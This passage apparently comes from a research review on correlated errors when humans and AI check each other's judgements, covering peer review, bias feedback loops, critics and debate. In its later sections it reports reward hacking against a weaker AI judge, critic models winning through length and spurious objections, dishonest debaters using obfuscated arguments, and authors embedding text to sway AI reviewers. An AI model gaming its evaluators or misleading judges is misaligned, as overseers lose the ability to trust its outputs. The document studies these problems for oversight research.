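In practice, further checks can provide almost no information about whether the first judgement was right. Yang and colleagues examined records from LLMBar, a test of how well models judge which of two answers follows an instruction. On its deliberately misleading examples, further judgements supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when that choice was right and 68.5% when it was wrong.

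Asking one model the same question repeatedly can also produce agreement on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and maths questions, with 50 attempts at a time. Ding concluded that a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness only under certain conditions, and found that models from different providers shared confident errors more often than chance would predict.

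### When a fresh label tells more

A fresh label can be more informative than another inspection if the shared bias affects it less. Someone who labels a case without seeing the current label, for instance, can't be swayed by it. Suppose the label in the example has passed two inspections, and half of wrong labels come from a shared bias. A fresh label would agree with a right label 90% of the time, with a wrong label that comes from the bias 50%, and with any other wrong label 10%.

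| Next check | Result | Probability that the original label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Third inspection | Pass | 81.8% |
| Third inspection | Fail | 72.4% |
| Fresh label | Agrees | 89.2% |
| Fresh label | Disagrees | 43.8% |

The inspection cannot change the decision, because the original label remains the better choice whatever the inspection finds. A fresh label can, because if it disagrees with the original, the original is more likely wrong than right. Neither label is very certain in that case, so it may be worth paying for arbitration.

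The advantage depends on the 50% figure. If the fresh label agreed with the biased one 90% of the time, it would expose the bias no better than an inspection. Yang and colleagues prove that a fresh label provides extra information on average unless the bias distorts the label and the inspection equally, relative to how reliable each is.

### How well JABER worked

Yang and colleagues first tested JABER in simulations with a single shared bias and high penalties for errors. JABER reduced the total cost by an average of 4.65%, with a range of 0.6% to 13.2%, compared with a version that estimated correctness and bias as if they were unrelated. Compared with a version that looked only one step ahead, it reduced the total cost by 10.05% when errors carried a high penalty and by 3.4% when the penalty was lower.

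A later test used real language models to check 40 factual claims. Eight of the initial labels were wrong. The models that inspected and relabelled the claims received the same background information, which could be misleading. JABER got all 40 final labels right, while a version that ignored shared bias got 39 right. A difference of one claim is weak evidence that JABER is more accurate.

JABER cost 2.67% less than the version with separate estimates and 16.99% less than the version that looked one step ahead, though all three got all 40 right. It saved money mainly by avoiding unnecessary checks. For instance, it used 36 inspections, compared with 58 for the version with separate estimates. However, it did no better than a sequence of checks that the researchers fixed in advance using the same estimates of correctness and bias, so choosing the order of checks as it went brought no extra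 benefit.

In one case, the initial label correctly rejected the false claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. But the background information wrongly gave the date as 22 September. The model that inspected the label and the one that relabelled the claim both followed this information, so a wrong label replaced the right one. JABER estimated a 75.6% chance that the new label was right and sent the claim to arbitration. The arbitrating model, which had not seen the background information, looked up the evidence itself and restored the correct label.

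JABER needs advance estimates of how reliable each type of check is, how common shared biases are, and how strongly they affect each check. For the factual claims, the researchers estimated these values from 16 other claims with known answers. In simulations, moderately wrong values raised the total cost by a median of 0.17% and at most 4.19%. A test on health questions went worse. In one version, the calibration estimated that fresh labels were 72.7% accurate, when they were actually 80% accurate. As a result, JABER left every question unresolved, although relabelling them would have cost less as long as fresh labels were cheap.

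The savings also depended on the penalties. With one set of lower penalties for the factual claims, JABER cost 19% more than the version with separate estimates. An institution would therefore need to test JABER with its own costs and with cases whose answers it knows.

### Blind first judgements

An institution can keep checks more independent by having each checker record a judgement before seeing the other's. Shi and colleagues asked 416 people to judge material such as AI agents' plans that might be unsafe, and took the most common answer from each group of three. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups without AI help were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet.

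Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because people with help did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. An institution that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that people with help corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors. The researchers did not assign the help at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

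Experiments that varied the order of information also support this rule. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people more when they appeared before the customer reviews than after them. The customer reviews had the same influence in either position.

People who make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts who had already made their own assessments moved about halfway towards the AI's on average. So the institution should keep the first judgement alongside the revised one. If a referee gives a paper 4, reads an AI review that supports an 8 and changes the score to 6, the area chair should see that the independent score was 4.

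Checkers also need to be blind to anything that could mislead them both, such as an AI summary of the paper.

### Planted cases with known answers

Checkers who judge blind can still make the same errors, so an institution also needs to measure how often this happens. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes how to create test cases for this. The tester works out the correct answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces one known error into another copy. The checkers then examine the altered copy, once with neutral instructions and once with an explicit request to look for errors. The tester recalculates any figures, asks each checker to quote the text that shows where the error is, and records how long the checker took and what information was available.

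Suppose a conference plants 400 errors in papers that its referees and an AI both check. The referees miss 40, the AI misses 20, and both miss 10. Then p₁ = 10%, p₂ = 5% and FA = 2.5%. Rearranging the formula for false agreement gives

ρ = (0.025 − 0.10 × 0.05) / (√(0.10 × 0.90) × √(0.05 × 0.95)) = 0.31

If the checkers' errors were unrelated, the conference should expect both to miss only 2 of the planted errors. With 100 planted errors, the expected number missed by both would be 0.5 if the checkers' errors were unrelated and 2.5 if the correlation were about 0.3, and these are too close to tell apart reliably. The result applies only to the kinds of error tested, so a low correlation on arithmetic slips is little evidence of whether the checkers share a preference for famous universities.

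Planted cases can also be used to train people to oversee AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases in this training where the AI is known to be wrong. It adds that people must know they are allowed to overrule the AI, and that doing so should not harm their careers.

### Auditing agreements as well as disagreements

Planted cases may differ from the errors in ordinary work, so institutions should also audit some real cases on which the checkers agreed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements to see whether people are approving whatever the AI outputs. It also suggests that people give a written reason when they agree with the AI, not only when they overrule it.

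A small audit can miss a serious problem. If an auditor examines 100 randomly chosen agreements and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without an error.

Auditors can find more errors by starting with the agreements in which one checker was unsure. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less certain probe. In the least confident tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of the whole set. But this approach tends to miss errors that both checkers make confidently, and it cannot show how common errors are overall, so an audit should also include some randomly chosen cases.

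Disagreements still need attention, and choosing the more confident checker is not a reliable way to settle them. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures for choosing between human and AI answers. Even the best rule for each combination was, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever source was better overall.

In both kinds of audit, the auditor needs evidence that the checkers did not have, as the arbitrating model had in the case of *The Hobbit*. For a scientific paper, the auditor might get this evidence by going back to the data or rerunning the analysis. On criteria without ground truth, such as significance, the auditor can only offer another opinion, which may reflect the same bias.

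## How repeated checking can spread bias and invite gaming

A conference that measures how often its referees and its AI make the same mistakes may find that the overlap grows. People learn from the AI systems they work with, and developers train AI systems on people's judgements, so each side can pick up the other's errors. Authors also learn what an AI checker rewards, and may adjust their papers to suit it.

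### From a slight human bias to a larger one

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how a bias passes from people to an AI and back. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total. In the main one, 50 people viewed 100 groups of twelve faces, each shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

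The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, half of which were more sad. The model classified 65% of the 300 as more sad.

Another 50 people did the task, first alone and later with the model. On each trial with the model, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer, and could change their own. When the model's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time. More importantly, their initial answers also shifted. When they worked alone, they called 49.9% of the groups more sad. With the model, the share averaged 56.3% in their initial answers, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They could not have been copying, because they gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for that group.

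People who worked alone tended to lose their bias with practice. The original 50 participants said "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% after that. The model had learned from all of their answers, including the early ones, and it gave later participants a bias that people had been losing on their own.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their experiment covers one round of this process, because they did not train a second model on the answers of people who had worked with the first. Participants also remained less biased than the model, so the experiment does not show how far the bias would grow.

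### Why noisy answers exaggerate a bias

A model that learns to predict people's answers will be right most often if it always gives the more likely answer. Suppose that 35 of 100 groups of faces are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy, and 30 are hard to judge. People get the clear ones right and label 18 of the 30 hard ones sad, so they label 53 groups sad in total. A model that cannot tell the hard ones apart will match people's answers most often by labeling all 30 sad, so it labels 65 groups sad in total.

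The less people's answers depend on the faces, the more a model gains by favouring the commoner answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the same kind of model on answers with different amounts of noise:

| Answers the model learned from | Share correct | Share "more sad" | Model's share "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
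| Participants' answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 53% | 100% |

The last three sets of answers had the same bias, but the model trained on random answers called every group of faces "more sad". The faces did not help it predict those answers. Always saying "more sad" would match 53% of them, while saying it at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2%.

Referees' scores are also noisy, so a model trained to predict their verdicts could exaggerate their biases in the same way. If a model calculates a 53% chance that people would say "more sad", reporting that probability describes their slight bias accurately. The exaggeration comes from reporting only the likelier answer, because the model then says "more sad" every time. A checking tool should therefore show how close each decision was.

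Language models may exaggerate biases too. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o's tendency to judge competence from faces appeared stronger than people's. Forcing the model to choose between two faces could alone explain this result, but the bias also appeared stronger when the model rated faces on a nine-point scale. The researchers had told the model to rely on its instincts when uncertain, which may have contributed.

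### The AI's answers and the AI label

Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with 50 people to test whether people would pass on the bias in the same way. These people saw the original participants' answers and then judged new groups of faces by themselves. They said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the original participants. The people who then worked with their answers did not become significantly more biased.

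Two further groups received false information about whose answers they were seeing:

| Whose answers participants saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | The AI's | 33% | 6.4 points |
| The AI's | Another person's | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Other people's | An AI's | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Other people's | Another person's | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

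The label strongly affected whether participants gave way in a disagreement. Its effect on the bias they learned was less clear and appeared only over time. The answers themselves affected learning more than the label did, probably because the AI's answers were more biased and more consistent.

The comparison shows that in this task the AI enlarged the bias and people did not. It does not show that people learn a bias more readily from an AI than from an equally biased person, because the human answers contained much less bias. A panel of referees who all strongly favoured famous universities might well pass that preference on to a new colleague.

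### An accurate AI improves judgement

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs. One always gave the correct answer, and another overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. The third was wrong by as much on average as the biased program, but its estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low. Participants again gave their own estimate before they saw the program's.

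After working with the biased program, participants overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone. The accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-up experiments where people worked with only one program, these effects were larger and grew over time. The noisy program did not make people significantly more biased, although its answers were as inaccurate as the biased program's.

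The same process can therefore spread either a bias or an improvement. But the accurate program in effect showed participants the correct answer after every trial. This kind of training could work for radiologists, using scans with known diagnoses, but not for referees judging novelty, which has no ground truth.

Participants were poor at judging how much each program had influenced them. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence. They also thought the biased program had influenced them no more than the noisy one. A referee who feels unaffected by an AI's flags may therefore be mistaken.

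People can also pick up a bias just from seeing an AI's output. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six faces, one of which was a white man's, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

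### After the AI is switched off

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether people keep an AI's bias once they no longer see its advice. Participants played clinicians classifying tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples, including 10 of one type that it always got wrong. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI's advice.

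In one of the three experiments, half of the 198 participants read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. After the AI was switched off, participants who hadn't read the warning misclassified about 28% of the samples of the type the AI had got wrong, while those who had read it misclassified about 14%. Both groups misclassified only about 5% of samples with the opposite mix of colours, which should have been equally difficult. The AI's bias therefore still affected people's answers, and the warning roughly halved this effect.

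However, the warning made no significant difference to how participants classified ambiguous samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In another experiment, participants who had read the warning and worked with the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it. The tests without AI also came minutes after the advice, so they are weak evidence of what a referee would do a year later.

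This warning may have worked better than warnings about people's own bias because people's bias blind spot does not extend to an AI's bias. But people also need a reason to act on a warning, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned nothing for being fair.

### Evidence from language models

Glickman and Sharot's main experiment used an image classifier. The closest test with a language model comes from Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. In four experiments, 782 people chose words to describe the characters of strangers from their faces, first alone and later with advice. In two of the experiments, the advice was a description written by GPT-3.5 around traits the researchers had selected. Descriptions that matched gender stereotypes made participants' choices more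 stereotypical. Descriptions that contradicted the stereotypes removed and even reversed participants' original bias, though they had a weaker influence than the stereotypical ones.

Participants could see the advice while they chose, so the experiments show that people followed it but not that they learned from it. The researchers also set the bias themselves instead of letting the model learn it from people.

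An AI can't pass on a bias it doesn't have. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which students used a German-language AI assistant for a peer-review task. The researchers found no significant gender bias in either the assistant's suggestions or what the students wrote.

People can also easily blame an AI for a bias they already had. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of people on a forecasting website. The patterns of errors across subjects were already very similar before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. The paper suggests that the models inherited people's errors, and that the danger is a "bias lock", in which a model confirms the mistake of someone who might otherwise have changed their mind. A conference therefore cannot tell whether its AI has influenced its referees just by finding that the two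 share a bias. It needs a record of what the referees did before the AI was introduced, or a randomly chosen group of referees who work without it.

### The loop in mutual checking

Suppose a conference receives many borderline papers. Referees reject 55% of those that use simulated data and 45% of those that use real data, although both kinds are equally good. The conference trains an AI tool on these verdicts. If the tool always gives the more likely verdict, it will recommend rejecting every borderline paper with simulated data and accepting every one with real data.

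The tool then flags the 45% of verdicts in each group that went the other way. If referees change a third of the flagged verdicts, they end up rejecting 70% of the papers with simulated data and 30% of the others. The gap in rejection rates grows from 10 points to 40, even though each flag may have looked like a reasonable request to reconsider.

The tool would also appear to have become more accurate, because its recommendations match 70% of the revised verdicts but matched only 55% of the original ones. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports this effect in an experiment in which 410 people labelled themes in excerpts from community discussions. Those who saw suggestions from a language model often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels. When the researchers treated these labels as the correct answers, the same models scored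 significantly higher. People who saw suggestions were also more confident that they understood the task, but they did not work faster.

If the conference retrains its tool on the revised verdicts, the new version will learn from data the old one influenced. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases build up this way from one generation of models to the next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* reports some evidence from real conversations with GPT models, in which the diversity of people's ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but the drop may also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or changed how people used them.

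The evidence for each link varies:

| Link in the loop | Evidence | Status for peer review |
|---|---|---|
| An AI learns people's bias and enlarges it | Measured with faces by Glickman and Sharot | Inferred |
| People who work with a biased AI become more biased in their own judgements | Measured by Glickman and Sharot and Vicente and Matute, in short sessions | Inferred |
| AI-assisted judgements make the AI look more accurate | Measured in text labelling by Schroeder and colleagues | Inferred |
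| Reviewers respond to an AI's flags | Measured in the ICLR trial | Measured for the text of reviews, with little change in scores |
| An AI retrained on the revised judgements becomes more biased | Argued, with indirect evidence from GPT use | Inferred |

Even the first link is uncertain for peer review. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that a language model rated the same manuscripts more highly when they appeared to come from prestigious universities. But no human referees rated those manuscripts, so the researchers could not compare the model's bias with people's.

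The loop also depends on how the conference uses its data. Wang and colleagues' design uses a fixed model, which would not learn from chairs' decisions unless the organisers retrained it or rewrote its instructions. A conference that wants to retrain its tool can keep each referee's original verdict and train the tool only on verdicts reached without AI. This would stop the tool from learning directly from the changes it caused, though referees who have used it for years may have picked up some of its tendencies.

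### Errors that repeat everywhere

If many conferences use the same AI, its errors will recur at all of them, whereas errors spread across many human referees partly cancel out. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that this is a reason not to let current AI systems write reviews.

Suppose that one referee in five takes 2 points off any paper from an obscure university, and that each paper has four referees. These papers lose 0.4 points on average, but 41% of them get four fair referees and lose nothing. A rejected paper can go to another conference, where it may get fairer referees. Now suppose instead that an AI takes 0.4 points off every such paper. The average loss is the same, but every paper now loses points, and a rejected paper will lose the same 0.4 points at any other conference that uses the AI.

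The example also shows a limit to the argument, because a prejudice that many referees share does not cancel out. Papers from obscure universities are therefore at a disadvantage under either system. And if an AI has the same flaw everywhere, a tester can look for it with thousands of matched cases and the developer can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do for thousands of referees.

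Baumann and colleagues support their argument with data from ICLR 2026, where detection software classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. In a separate test on 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did, which fits the overlap that Kim and colleagues found. Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews did. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time using human scores, compared with 71% using AI scores. As with Wen's analysis of earlier ICLR decisions, this difference may show only which scores the chairs followed.

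Banning AI may not keep its errors out of human reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, after flagging reviews by people who had broken their agreement not to use language models. If several referees of a paper privately consult the same chatbot and repeat its error, the chair may mistake that error for several independent objections.

### Gaming the AI and gaming people

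Conferences that use the same AI checker also share its weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues found that rewording a paper, without any new research, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Scores rose with models from both companies they tested. A trick that works on a widely used AI can work at every conference that relies on it, whereas deceiving one human referee does not help an author with the next.

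Baumann and colleagues argue that better writing doesn't justify the higher scores, because most of the changes were stylistic and some of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The revised papers also became more alike, so authors who write for an AI reviewer could gradually make scientific writing more uniform. The test used only AI reviewers, so it can't show whether the same changes would have impressed human referees.

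*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) and *AI reviewers make it easier to get research published* (ThePrint, 2026) covered these findings in July, when the researchers presented them at ICML in Seoul. Both articles cover the same study, so they don't add independent evidence. But authors do try to influence AI reviewers, and *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that text intended to do this has appeared in published papers.

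People game human review as well. In a collusion ring, researchers secretly arrange to give one another's papers good reviews. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) notes that an Elsevier journal retracted more than 100 papers over authorship problems and editors' conflicts of interest. King and Worthington, who favour a larger role for AI, list reviewers' self-serving conduct and resistance to unorthodox findings among the failings of human review.

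Baumann and colleagues accept that human review is flawed. They cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other referees. But they argue that no single attack works on all referees. This is convincing for individual referees but less so for editors, because one dishonest editor can affect every paper they handle. An AI with no personal ties could help to expose such an editor, for instance by flagging reviews that praise a paper without giving reasons. Members of a collusion ring could then learn to write reviews that pass the check.

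Baumann and colleagues would allow AI in peer review, but they ask conferences to test whether a tool resists manipulation before it can influence decisions, measure its false-positive rate, and publish its instructions and the model it uses. They cite evidence that tools for finding errors in papers can have false-positive rates as high as 35%.

Two conferences are running experiments of the kind they recommend. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with free use of a language model, or with more structured AI assistance. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which help each reviewer had. EMNLP 2026, a language-technology conference, shows AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have replied to the human reviews, so the AI cannot influence the reviewers. NeurIPS could also test whether reviewers learn bias from AI by asking all of them to assess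 a few more papers without it and comparing the three groups.

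## Supervising AI when human judgement is systematically wrong

A conference creates a feedback loop by accident when it retrains its tool on verdicts the tool has influenced, but developers of language models train on human judgements deliberately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then adjusts the first model until its answers score highly with the second. If raters consistently make the same mistake, this process rewards answers that exploit the mistake. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) lists length, persuasiveness and agreement with the rater's views among the things besides correctness that ratings can reward.

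Suppose raters catch 90% of a model's ordinary wrong answers, but only 20% of those written in a confident, expert tone. If 10 out of 100 wrong answers have that tone, raters catch 83 (81 ordinary ones and 2 confident ones). Training reinforces answers that raters approve, so the tone becomes more common. Once all 100 wrong answers have it, raters catch only 20, although they are as careful as before. A test of the raters before training would greatly overstate how many errors they catch afterwards.

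Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared this with the board game Go in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns moves that work against that opponent but loses badly to a strong one.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with an AI judge in place of human raters. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted its solution. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, a problem called reward hacking. The researchers could detect it because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training. A developer without one would have seen only the rising reward.

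### AI critics

One remedy is to give the rater an AI critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's output. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They trained models on human-written criticisms of summaries, then showed the models' own criticisms to raters. Raters who saw them found about 50% more flaws. The criticisms also helped raters find flaws in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. However, the models seemed to detect some flaws that they left out of their criticisms.

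OpenAI's next critic looked for bugs in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, so the researchers knew which errors the critic should find. On ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred the critic's comments to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

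OpenAI trained this critic on human ratings too, so raters' mistakes can distort the critic just as they can distort the model it checks. If raters can't tell a real bug from an invented one, training rewards the critic for inventing bugs that sound real.

Another approach is to give people only the cases where they have an advantage. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paid raters and an AI model checked whether statements were factually correct. When the model was highly confident, it outperformed every form of human rating, including ratings by people with AI help. When it was less confident, people were more accurate. A developer could therefore accept the model's confident ratings and send the rest to people, but then nobody would see the errors the model makes confidently.

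Kenton and colleagues used a critic during training. One copy of the model, called Alice, wrote a solution, and another, called Bob, argued that it was wrong. The weaker judge read both and decided whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward rose and Bob's fell the more often the judge accepted Alice's answer.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
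| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The critic, Bob, also exploited the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and longer and won on almost every problem. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some similar way. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

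A word limit worked because the researchers knew which bias to block. They could find that bias quickly by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key. A developer who relies on people to judge open-ended research has no answer key and may not know which of the judges' biases the critic is exploiting.

### Debate before a human judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors. The debaters can also narrow the dispute. If they disagree about a thousand-line proof, they can identify the one line on which the rest depends, and the judge needs to assess only that line. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones against an equally capable opponent.

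*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. The five experiments with people had 507 participants in total.

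| Judges | What they used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with weighted votes | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, while a single adviser did not. But the people who read debates started below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, so some of their improvement could have come from losing confidence in a wrong belief and then guessing. The people with a single adviser started at 51% and could not have gained in this way, so the comparison favours debate more than it appears to. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically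 significant.

A correct general belief can still lead a judge to the wrong conclusion about a specific claim. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) gives the example of someone who correctly believes that masks protect against COVID-19. This person may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, because it sounds like an argument against masks.

Liu and colleagues tested whether debaters can win through rhetoric. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

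The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from about 7 to 11 points, but the study had too few participants to establish the effect of any single technique.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so rhetoric chosen less carefully would probably have a weaker effect. But training selects in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever wins. In a real debate, both sides could learn the same techniques, and their effects might cancel out. The experiment didn't test this, since only one side used them at a time.

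Irving described a harder problem in the interview. At OpenAI, the researcher Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, before a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found that they could win with a long, complicated argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that a real flaw could be pointed out. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. They can mislead even an unbiased judge, because nobody in the debate can supply the evidence needed to decide.

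### A debate that allows for human error

In May 2025, AISI researchers set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to show four things:

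1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after the system goes into use.
4. The company can tolerate the few errors that remain.

The second claim relies on a form of debate designed to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. One side breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The method works only when small changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion. In the 2026 interview, Irving still said that researchers have no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

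The second claim also assumes that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge. Irving proposed a way to weaken this assumption in a post for AISI. His proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε (epsilon), but that nobody knows which ones.

Alice again argues that a claim is true, and Bob that it is false. Their debate breaks the claim into simple questions, which people answer. Bob may mark some questions and replace people's answers to them with any others. The marked questions must satisfy

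P(Bob marks x) ≤ ε

where x is a question drawn at random from an agreed distribution, μ (mu). If μ gives 20 questions equal weight and ε is 5%, Bob may change one answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that seems true only because people have answered some questions wrongly. If those errors make up no more than ε of the questions, Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. Alice's argument then fails, so a false claim cannot win as long as people's error rate is within the limit and Bob can find the errors.

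But Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones. A true claim wins only if its support survives every set of changes that Bob is allowed to make. Suppose the claim is that a paper's main result is correct, and Alice can offer two lines of support:

- **The original experiment:** the calculations are right, and the instrument was accurate.
- **A repeat by another laboratory:** it found the same effect, and its instrument was accurate.

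Each line needs both of its parts, but either line is enough to establish the claim. People answer yes to all four questions.

| Answers Bob may change | Original experiment only | Both, with separate instruments | Both, with the same instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alice wins | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| 1 | Bob wins | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| 2 | Bob wins | Bob wins | Bob wins |

Bob can defeat both lines of support by changing one answer if the laboratories borrowed the same instrument, but only one if they used separate instruments. The protocol therefore rewards Alice for finding support that doesn't all depend on one human judgement. However, some true claims will lose because nobody can find enough separate support for them.

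Bob has to decide in advance how to treat every question that could arise, and the full list would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the claim but before the debate begins. Cliff decides whether to mark each question as it comes up, and is then reset. The organisers can check that Cliff stays within the limit by trying it on questions drawn from μ. But Cliff would have to plan the whole attack before hearing Alice's argument, which may be too hard. Irving thinks building up the list during the debate might help, but doesn't know how to do it when different parts of an argument raise overlapping questions.

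### Which questions count, and how often people get them wrong

The limit means little until someone chooses μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the ones trained debaters end up asking, and the two sets could be very different.

Suppose people are wrong on 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary questions. A debate might use only 20 questions, and a debater trained to win could steer it towards 20 of those 1,000. People would then be wrong on every question in the debate, despite being 99% accurate in general. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety.

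Letting Bob change 1% of ordinary answers would defeat this trick, but it would also make the debate useless. Bob could change 1,000 answers, more than enough to cover all 20 questions in any debate, including an honest one. A comment on the post gives the extreme example of asking whether a given computer program will ever stop running. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could change all the relevant ones.

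Measuring ε over the questions that debaters actually ask avoids this, because 5% of 20 questions is only one. Developers can identify those questions by watching the trained debaters, but they don't know how often people get them wrong. The error rate is probably higher than for ordinary questions, since a dishonest debater gains by looking for people's weak points, and it may rise as training continues.

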